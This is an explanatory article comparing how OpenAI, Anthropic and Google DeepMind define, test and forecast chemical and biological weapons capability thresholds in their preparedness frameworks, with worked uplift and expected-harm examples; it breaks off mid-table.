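# Preparedness frameworks and CBRN capability thresholds: how they are defined, tested and forecast

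## What preparedness frameworks and capability thresholds are

A preparedness framework is a policy in which a company that builds AI models sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what protections it must have in place once a model has them. Companies use different names for these policies: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with such a policy.

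Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability that trigger a stated response. In the October 2024 revision of its policy, Anthropic (2024) defined a threshold as a level fixed in advance that signals that the risk would rise meaningfully under the model's current safeguards and that those safeguards need an upgrade. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and help with making biological weapons was among the dangers the policies cover most often.

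### The if-then structure

The developer names a harm, describes an ability that would make the harm more likely, tests its models for that ability, and promises certain safeguards for any model that has it. In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the approach, the developer also promises to delay release, and if necessary further development, until the safeguards are ready.

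The promise is conditional because nobody can say in advance which abilities a new model will have. In a text for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car might unexpectedly gain a dangerous ability, such as a rocket boost. A conditional promise lets people agree on a policy even if they disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive, because it requires safeguards only when a model is dangerous and little more than testing until then. The developer's security staff also learn what they have to build and roughly how long they have.

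Developers reserve these frameworks for very large harms. Anthropic (2023) had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks the company tracks this way: plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. The last criterion is important because it makes sense to prepare beforehand for harms like a weapons attack, which happens once and cannot be undone. Harms that build up through many small incidents fit the frameworks poorly, and the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends watching for those and reacting to them instead.

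### Origins

The idea dates from 2023, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, which later became METR, were developing the general scheme of a "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first such policy from a major AI company that September. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels the US government uses for handling dangerous biological materials. It described in detail only ASL-2, for the models of the day, and ASL-3, for the next step up, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a "Beta" framework that graded models from Low to Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy. Google DeepMind (2024) published its own framework on 17 May 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

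Four days later, the practice spread well beyond these three companies. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies voluntarily undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Governments made a looser commitment. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work together on shared thresholds, with help in building biological and chemical weapons as one of the examples. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

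### One model through the cycle

Suppose a developer is about to train a model called Larch. The steps in this invented example come from published policies and the Carnegie Endowment primer.

The developer has already named the harm, which is that a person without specialist training uses an AI model in place of an expert adviser and produces a weapon capable of mass killing. It then has to describe the model capability that would make this more likely. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives an unusually concrete example, in which a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000, six months and no deep experience in the field would, with the model's advice, have a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Most of the CBRN thresholds that developers have published contain no numbers of this kind.

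Testing starts while Larch is still in training. The early frameworks tied the testing schedule to "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's trigger for a full assessment was a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements to an existing model.

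The developer begins with the tests that are easiest to run, which are sets of questions about biology and chemistry. It runs them on a version of Larch without refusal training, because an attacker might get around the refusals or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A low score can show that Larch is below the threshold, since a model that cannot answer questions about a subject is unlikely to guide anyone through it, and testing could then stop until the next round. Even if Larch does as well as specialists, it may still be below the threshold, because answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through months of practical work.

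The developer's ideal experiment would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment, let half of them use Larch, and count how many in each half produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so the nearest substitute is a laboratory study in which volunteers attempt harmless tasks that resemble the hard parts of making a weapon. Such studies are expensive and slow.

So the people in charge usually decide on incomplete evidence. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic sent a written report to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Larch's developer cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, so it treats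 the threshold as crossed.

That triggers the "then" half, which requires the developer to have protections that stop users from getting the dangerous help and security that stops thieves from taking the weights. Before release, a red team, a group whose job is to attack the model's protections, tries to break them. If it succeeds, the developer delays Larch's release. Developers sometimes delay real models too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The cycle continues after release because better prompting and new tools can bring out more ability from a model whose weights have not changed.

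The weak point of these frameworks is that the developer writes the rules, runs the tests and judges the results. After two and a half years with its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones. But it had found that some of the protections it envisaged for later levels might be impossible for one company alone, and it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

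### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with a stated set of other tools, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether the model counts as dangerous.

In a hypothetical study, volunteers attempt a difficult laboratory task. Of those who have only the internet, 10% complete it, and of those who also have a new AI model, 20% do. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a twofold uplift. In a second study, the comparison group uses an AI model from two years earlier, and 16% of them succeed. The uplift is now 20 divided by 16, or 1.25, even though the new model is just as capable as before. If the developer had set its threshold at 1.5, the model would cross it in the first study but not in the second.

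A worse problem with moving the baseline forward each generation is that small uplifts compound. If each new model gives a 1.25-fold uplift over the one before, the success rate rises from 10% to about 24% after four generations, even though no single comparison looks alarming.

In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic measured risk against search engines and textbooks and left out other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each developer excuses its own dangerous model by citing another developer's. The policy allowed a model's level to fall if society's defences improved. Other developers also chose baselines from before the current wave of AI. METR quotes OpenAI's baseline as the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind's as a world without generative AI.

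If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, a developer that restricts its own arguably keeps little from an attacker and a lot from ordinary researchers. OpenAI's policy partly allows for this by letting the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

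Comparing a model against a fixed baseline and against a moving one measures different things. A fixed baseline measures how far AI as a whole has changed what an attacker can do, while a moving baseline measures what one more release adds. The fixed baseline suits the question of whether a model has reached a threshold, because the public is exposed to the total effect. The moving baseline is relevant afterwards, when a company decides how much a given safeguard is worth.

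A ratio alone can also mislead. A rise from one success in a thousand to two in a thousand is a twofold uplift, but only one more person in a thousand succeeds. For this reason, the ideal experiment in the Carnegie Endowment primer requires people with the model to outperform the control group and to succeed reasonably often.

### What CBRN covers, and why biology dominates

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Governments have long grouped these weapons together, and AI developers adopted the term but do not give the four equal attention. In 2023 Anthropic named biological weapons as its first area of effort. Of the four, Google DeepMind's first framework set thresholds only for biology, with the others as candidates for later. In 2025 OpenAI kept biological and chemical capabilities among the risks it formally tracks and moved nuclear and radiological ones to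 a list of research topics for which it was still developing threat models and tests.

One reason is the scale of the possible harm. A chemical release or a radiological device affects the people near it, but a disease can spread from person to person, so the harm need not be proportional to the amount of pathogen the attacker made. When OpenAI explained its Critical level in 2023, it cited high mortality, ease of transmission and the possibility of millions of deaths.

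The threats also differ greatly in the materials they require. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely and very few facilities can make, so good advice alone is not enough to build one. Controls on radioactive sources similarly limit radiological weapons. OpenAI noted that the material requirements for biological and chemical threats are less onerous. For those threats, the bottleneck is more often expertise, which a language model might supply. This depends on current controls and could change. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that tight enough restrictions on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert help.

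Biological knowledge is also dual-use, meaning that the same facts serve medicine and weapons, so a developer cannot simply have its model refuse everything in the area. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how OpenAI handled this with GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. It has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but it refused 9.4% of one set of questions about biological risk, while Astra refused 29.2%. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations it has approved.

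### Ability, declaration and harm

People arguing about thresholds often confuse three dates: when a model first has an ability, when its developer declares that it does, and when somebody uses that ability to cause harm. These dates could be years apart, and the harm may never happen.

A model can have a capability before anyone has looked for it. Testers see only what they manage to bring out, so people estimate when a model crossed a threshold, often afterwards and never very precisely.

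A declaration is a company's decision, and it can come too early or too late. Anthropic wrote of a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, so that date does not establish when, or whether, Claude became able to help a novice build a weapon.

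On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. It said it reached the firmer verdict after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. Infobae reports that OpenAI classed GPT-Rosalind-6 as High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, but cautioned that its tests measure particular skills and do not fully examine the ability to cause biological harm.

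Forecasting when a company will announce that a model has crossed a threshold therefore means forecasting both the company's caution and its models' capabilities. The framework's wording can also change. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

For a capable model to lead to harm, someone must want to carry out an attack, get useful help despite the safeguards, obtain materials and equipment, and succeed at the practical work. Few people have the expertise for such weapons today, and fewer also want to use it. A capable model would give more people that expertise but would not create new motives. Several years without an attack after a threshold declaration could mean that the declaration was a false alarm, that the safeguards worked, or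 that the danger was real but nobody had yet tried to exploit it.

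## How developers word their CBRN thresholds

A capability threshold is usually a sentence or two long, and a small change of wording can change which models cross it. Most CBRN thresholds have the same five parts: the people a model would help, the tools they would have without it, the part of the work it helps with, the weapon they would end up with, and the damage that weapon could do. Suppose a developer writes that a model is dangerous if it gives biology graduates much more help than a search engine in making a known weapon that could kill thousands. If the developer replaces "biology graduates" with "experienced research teams", a model that gives clear explanations of textbook methods no longer crosses the threshold, because those teams already know them. If it replaces "making" with "making and releasing", a model that is useful only in the laboratory may not cross it either. Developers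 often leave out one of the five parts, and whoever applies the threshold then has to decide what it should be.

### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy, has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" assistance is help that novices could not have got without the model, assuming they had unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The term is slightly misleading because it covers a biology graduate but apparently not someone who has never studied science.

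OpenAI's High definition covers only creating the threat and has no casualty figure. A footnote that applies to the whole framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses its biological tests to judge whether a model is High or Critical for the whole biological and chemical category, because it considers biological threats potentially worse than chemical ones. This approach could in principle miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

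OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A, the most serious category that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses. A model is also Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole cycle of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention. This automation clause covers "regulated or novel" threats, so a model that could make an already known agent by itself would be Critical. Among the CBRN definitions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, only this clause concerns what a model can do alone; the rest concern how much a model helps people. OpenAI attaches no baseline to either part of the Critical definition.

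OpenAI also uses the 2021 date earlier, when it decides whether to track a risk formally. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. The kind of attacker matters for biology because governments ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, but a novice making such a weapon would be new. The risk must also be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the model to severe harm, and measurable, meaning that tests of the model closely track the potential for that harm. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for these criteria.

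Nuclear and radiological capabilities are still only on OpenAI's research list, but its draft description covers a model that meaningfully enables the creation of a radiological threat, or that enables or significantly speeds up work on a nuclear one, while the work stays undetected. OpenAI explains its caution in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for meeting its obligations under California and EU law. Much of the expertise behind a working nuclear weapon is classified, and OpenAI cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. These limits make it hard to call the risk measurable.

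In the companion document, OpenAI repeats the High and Critical definitions almost word for word as Tier 2 and Tier 3 and adds examples. A Tier 2 model gives expert-level answers that a non-specialist would struggle to find elsewhere and that make successful troubleshooting possible. Tier 1, the lowest tier, covers models that give minor uplift or that lower barriers for experts, but OpenAI's examples include help as substantial as step-by-step guidance with specific parameters.

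The two documents also set different minimum levels of harm. For legal purposes, OpenAI counts a risk if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, while its own policy starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The same sentence about novices therefore applies to a moderately large attack in one document and a far larger one in the other. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

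OpenAI's 2023 framework also graded models Low and Medium, but the company dropped those grades in 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the lower grades were worth keeping because they gave readers a scale for comparing models. It grants that they arguably had no other function, since everyone accepted the release of Medium models and every decent model was at least Medium.

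The 2025 wording may not last much longer, because OpenAI was already rewriting the policy in August 2026.

### Anthropic: from CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 to non-novel and novel weapons

Anthropic has reworded its thresholds several times. Its older policy had CBRN-3, which concerned novices, and in March 2025 the company added CBRN-4, which concerned state weapons programmes. In the same revision it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching that level, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and replaced the numbered CBRN levels with CB-1, for non-novel weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones, both limited to chemistry and biology. It revised CB-2 in May to fit the threat it had in mind more closely, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect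 in July.

A model reaches Anthropic's non-novel level if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and to deploy them. This is close to OpenAI's High, but two differences could matter. Anthropic's definition includes obtaining and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating the threat. Anthropic also writes "help", which is weaker than OpenAI's "enable" because a person can get a lot of help and still fail.

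Anthropic's definition of the non-novel level states no baseline, so readers cannot tell from it whether the baseline is still search engines and textbooks, as in the company's first policy. The severity is also unclear. In 2023 the company had thousands of deaths in mind. It now uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms AI might cause, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Few known weapons within a novice's reach would cause harm on that scale, so the word probably has to mean something less severe in this definition.

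The novel level is much more specific. A model reaches this level if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team that uses the model to take a new weapon from design to deployment. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

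Anthropic put most of the threshold's precise details in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds. Anthropic assumes that the team without the model still has access to the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must have the potential for consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Without these notes, careful readers could easily disagree about whether the threshold concerned a terrorist cell or a national laboratory.

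The older CBRN-4 level concerned models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's new wording covers more kinds of attacker but fewer kinds of help. The attacker no longer has to be a state, so a private group with a few million dollars and some good young scientists now counts. However, a general boost is no longer enough. For example, a model that lets every scientist in a state programme work twice as fast, but leaves the programme dependent on its one great specialist, arguably met the old wording but does not meet the new one. The new wording does cover a model that supplies the specialist's knowledge to a private group, which the old wording left out.

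### Google: critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind's first framework set CBRN thresholds only for biology. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a single critical level for all four kinds of weapon. A model reaches this level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in Google's reference scenarios and that uplift leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The baseline is a world without generative AI.

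Google describes attackers by their resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe novices by their training. A microbiologist with twenty years of experience and a small budget counts as a low-resourced actor under Google's wording but not as a novice under OpenAI's, so helping her would not make a model High. Google also does not separate known weapons from new ones, so its critical level covers threats that the other two companies divide between two levels.

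The threshold depends on more than the model because it refers to "expected harm", which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50,000 people, the expected harm is 50 deaths a year. A model that doubles either the chance of the attack or the death toll adds 50 expected deaths a year. To apply the definition, Google therefore has to assess what the model can do and also estimate how many people would try such an attack and how bad it would be, which tests of the model cannot show.

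In April 2026 Google also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds within a risk area. A model reaches the tracked level for CBRN if it gives the same actors enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google applies a lighter version of its safeguards process at this level. OpenAI's similarly named "tracked categories" are whole areas of risk, such as cybersecurity.

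| Level | Who gets help | Baseline | Which step | Which weapon | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creating the threat | Known biological or chemical | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars (for the whole framework) |
| OpenAI, Critical, with an expert | An expert | None given | Developing the threat | Novel | Comparable to a new CDC Class A agent |
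| OpenAI, Critical, automated | Nobody, because the model works alone | None given | The full engineering or synthesis cycle | Regulated or novel biological | As for High |
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | None given | Making or obtaining, and deploying | Non-novel chemical or biological | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Design through to deployment, in place of a top specialist | Novel chemical or biological | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
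| Google, critical | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Google's reference scenarios | Any CBRN | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google, tracked | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Google's reference scenarios | Any CBRN | Significant but not severe |

### The 2021 and 2023 baselines

The baselines are all fixed, but at different points. OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Google's baseline of a world without generative AI are nearly the same, because hardly anyone outside the field used language models for scientific advice in 2021. Anthropic's baseline is 2023, and GPT-4 came out in March of that year, so Anthropic counts only the help a newer model gives a weapons team beyond what a GPT-4-class model could already give.

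Anthropic attached the 2023 date only to the novel level, where it probably makes little difference. The models of 2023 were unlikely to replace a world-leading specialist, so a team that had them would still have needed to recruit one. The date would matter more for novices, who could get useful explanations from a 2023 chatbot.

Uplift over the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021, gets harder to measure as time passes. Ideally, the comparison group would have only the tools of that year. By 2026, ordinary search engines show AI-written answers, and volunteers have spent years learning from chatbots. Researchers can block websites, but they cannot restore volunteers' 2021 habits. They therefore have to estimate part of the comparison, and even an honest estimate could easily be wrong by enough to change the result for a model near the threshold.

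OpenAI's phrase "unlimited access" also leaves unclear whether saving a novice time counts as meaningful help. Suppose a model explains in one minute what a novice could have pieced together from journal articles in a month. On a strict reading, the model has added nothing, because a novice with unlimited access to the articles could have reached the same explanation. In practice, many people would give up before the month was over, so the answer depends on how patient OpenAI assumes the novice to be.

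### Two imagined models

Two invented models, Alder and Rowan, show where the definitions come apart.

Alder helps novices with one stage of making a known weapon and is useless for the rest. Suppose there are five stages, and Alder raises a biology graduate's chance of completing the one it helps with from 10% to 60%. If the graduate has a 90% chance at each of the other four, the chance of completing all five rises from about 6.6% to 39%. If the graduate has only a 10% chance at each of the other four, the overall chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. Alder makes success six times as likely in both cases.

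Under OpenAI's wording, Alder should be High when only one stage is hard, because it enables a good share of novices to create the threat. When all five are hard, almost every novice still fails, so it is a stretch to say that Alder enables them to create the threat. The examples in the OpenAI governance document don't settle the matter, because troubleshooting common failures belongs to Tier 1, successful troubleshooting at an expert's standard belongs to Tier 2, and Alder might be doing either.

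Anthropic's "significantly help" wording is easier to satisfy. A sixfold improvement seems significant even when the overall chance is tiny, so Alder might reach the non-novel level in both cases. But Anthropic's definition covers making or obtaining weapons *and* deploying them, and Alder gives no help with deployment. Someone who thinks a model has to help with both would conclude that Alder doesn't reach the level.

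Whether Alder reaches Google's threshold depends on how many people try. If 1,000 graduates attempt the version with five hard stages, Alder adds 0.05 expected successes. If each success would kill 10,000 people, that is 500 additional expected deaths. Google might well count that as reaching its threshold, although OpenAI would probably not call the model High. If only ten people ever try, Alder adds five expected deaths.

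Rowan is a model for professionals. A private team of experienced scientists, with a budget of several million dollars, is developing a new weapon. One of the few leading specialists in the field already works for them. Rowan cuts the project from four years to two, but the team would have finished without it.

Rowan does not meet OpenAI's High threshold, because nobody on the team is a novice. It does not meet Critical either, because Critical requires a model to enable an expert to develop the new threat, and this team could develop it without Rowan. The closest match in OpenAI's two documents is the bottom tier, which covers models that lower barriers for experts. Rowan also falls outside Anthropic's novel level, because it does not replace a specialist. If a moderately resourced state had been running the project in 2025, the same acceleration might have put Rowan over CBRN-4.

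Google might class Rowan as critical, because a team with a few million dollars is plausibly medium-resourced and making an attack possible two years earlier adds to the expected harm over those two years. If the specialist then resigned and Rowan could do her part of the work, Anthropic's threshold would also apply, provided the weapon could do damage on the scale of COVID-19. OpenAI's Critical level would probably apply too, because the team could no longer build the weapon without Rowan.

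Both models can meet Google's definition, and in the harder cases they meet it before they meet OpenAI's. That breadth makes Google's verdict harder to check. An outsider could look at what the team did to see whether Rowan had replaced a specialist, but to check Google's verdict they would also need to know its assumptions about how many such teams exist and what they intend.

### How much help is "meaningful"?

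All three companies use vague words for the amount of help. OpenAI writes "meaningful", Anthropic writes "significantly", and Google refers to "material" risk at its tracked level. Suppose a trial finds that 8% of novices complete a difficult task with a model and 5% complete it without one. If the trial is large enough, the researchers can be confident that the difference is real, but they cannot tell from the definitions whether three percentage points are meaningful. They also cannot tell how to treat a model that leaves the success rate unchanged but halves the time the successful novices need.

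Developers do use numbers when they test models. OpenAI treats a score of 80% on one test of knowledge about biological risk as an indication of High capability. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biology research, scored 85% when the company counted every refusal as a correct answer to allow for ability that safety training might hide. But the 80% score doesn't show how much a model must raise a novice's chance of success before OpenAI considers its help meaningful. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the policy contains no details of the capability tests.

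Anthropic has given the fullest reasons for not specifying tests in advance. Its policy relied on such tests until October 2024. It dropped them because they might miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold they represented, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In the current version, Anthropic adds that AI is developing too fast to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe and lets them choose the form of the argument. OpenAI similarly makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

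Anthropic's experience with its threshold for AI that automates AI research supports its caution. A model crosses that numerical threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and it concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Measuring a weapons programme that nobody can observe would be harder than measuring work in Anthropic's own offices.

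These are good reasons for not naming the tests in advance, but weaker reasons for not stating how much help is too much. A developer could set a fixed limit and leave the choice of test open, as the Carnegie Endowment primer did when it put the line at a 10% chance of success. The best objection is probably that nobody can measure such a probability, so a company would still be using its judgement while appearing to apply a rule. But even if nobody can measure it exactly, a stated probability would show outsiders how much risk a company is prepared to accept, which the word "meaningful" does not.

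Two companies could currently reach opposite conclusions from the same trial while each following its own policy. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would like third parties to decide whether a developer's argument is adequate, starting with auditors and standards bodies and perhaps leading to national regulation.

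## How a threshold is derived from a threat model

To put a number on "meaningful" help, a developer needs a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm it fears and how. The developer chooses a group of possible attackers, splits their path into broad stages such as planning, acquisition, production and delivery, and finds the stages that stop most of them today. It then asks what help would get them through those stages, and how much of that help would raise the risk beyond what it is willing to accept.

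In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) goes through these steps for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In his narrow scenario, one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose epidemics because they could kill far more people than most other attacks. He chose very small groups partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

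Righetti identified three barriers from published work and interviews with experts: knowing which pathogen would spread, doing the laboratory work, and running the operation without being caught. For each barrier, he described a test result that would show AI had lowered it. For laboratory work, the result is a randomised trial in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who complete a demanding virology task within three months. For operations, judges from the national security community have to give plans made with AI an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier exercise.

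The threshold depends on the attacker. A team of experienced virologists can already do the laboratory work, so its main barrier may be designing something new. This is why developers have a separate novel-threat threshold, and why specialised biological design tools (AI models trained on biological data) matter more for expert teams than for beginners. According to *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the engineering biology consortium EBRC, developers cannot tell which of these tools need restricted access until someone defines the threats.

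### The expected-harm formula

How much help is too much depends on expected harm, the quantity in Google's critical level. To estimate it, a developer can break it into four factors:

*expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success*

In an invented example, 1,000 people might attempt an attack, and each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, so there are about ten attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so one succeeds about once a century. If a successful attack kills 100,000 people, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. If a model makes success five times as likely, the expected harm rises to 5,000 deaths a year.

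The 0.1% is the product of the chances of success at several stages. For example, an attacker might have a 50% chance of making a workable plan, then a 10% chance of acquiring what the plan requires, a 20% chance of producing the weapon and a 10% chance of delivering it. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001. A model that raises the chance of acquisition from 10% to 50% makes overall success five times as likely, while one that makes planning certain only doubles the likelihood, because planning already succeeded half the time.

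Suppose the developer decides not to let the expected harm exceed 3,000 deaths a year. The overall chance of success can then triple at most. Perfect help with planning stays within that limit, but a model exceeds it by raising the chance of successful production from 20% to more than 60%, or of successful delivery from 10% to more than 30%. The developer can write these numbers into a threshold. A model could get full marks on a test of planning and still be below that threshold.

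### When stages depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities for each stage is correct only if each one refers to people who have already completed the earlier stages. Averages for a whole population can be badly misleading, because the same skills help at several stages. Suppose one person in ten can manage production and one in ten can manage delivery. Then 1% of people can do both if the two abilities are unrelated, but 10% can if the same people have both abilities.

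How much a model adds also depends on whether the same people have both abilities. If the abilities are unrelated, a model that enables everyone to manage production raises the share who can manage both production and delivery from 1% to 10%. If the same people have both, the share stays at 10%, because everyone the model helps still fails at delivery. But a model that teaches general laboratory skill may help at several stages, and doubling the chance of success at each of three stages makes overall success eight times as likely.

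Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, account for shared skill by estimating the chance of success at each stage separately for each kind of attacker. They also point out that a stage may have several routes through it. A developer that counts only one route underestimates the risk. For example, if an attacker can try three independent ways of acquiring materials, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

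The number of attempts can change as well. Righetti compares someone who expects a year of work to give a 1% chance of success with someone who expects three months of work to give a 20% chance, and thinks the second person is more likely to try. If the fivefold rise in the chance of success in the invented example also doubled the number of attempts, expected harm would be 10,000 deaths a year instead of 5,000.

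Most would-be attackers would also give up early. Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month of effort, about a third would last three months and only 8% would last a year. A model that makes a year-long project feasible therefore helps few of them, while one that shortens the project to three months could help many more.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The example's limit of 3,000 deaths a year is a risk threshold, because it sets the maximum acceptable risk. Developers mostly publish capability thresholds instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two and draws on industries that already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death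 that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

A risk threshold refers directly to the harm people care about, so a company can use it to compare biological and cyber risks in the same units and divide its safety budget accordingly. Setting the limit before estimating the risk also leaves the company less room to decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to focus more on whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm than on how likely that harm was. That can make a threshold too strict, for example if few attackers would have access to the model.

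The main difficulty is that the estimates are unreliable. Past incidents provide little data, so companies rely on modelling and expert judgement, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries.

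They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. This seems sensible, because a company can test a model far more reliably than it can estimate deaths. But uncertainty about deaths still affects where the company sets the capability threshold, and a precise test of the model can't correct a threshold set in the wrong place.

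For risks that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, rather than the ratio. Among the main developers' CBRN thresholds, Google's critical level is closest to this idea because it refers to "additional expected harm", but Google gives no number.

### Published estimates

Righetti has published a full calculation for his epidemic scenario. He divides potential attackers into people with a PhD in laboratory biology, science graduates, and others, and counts only those who could afford the equipment. Three figures in a table cell refer to these groups in that order.

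| | Baseline | With AI help in the laboratory and with operations |
|---|---|---|
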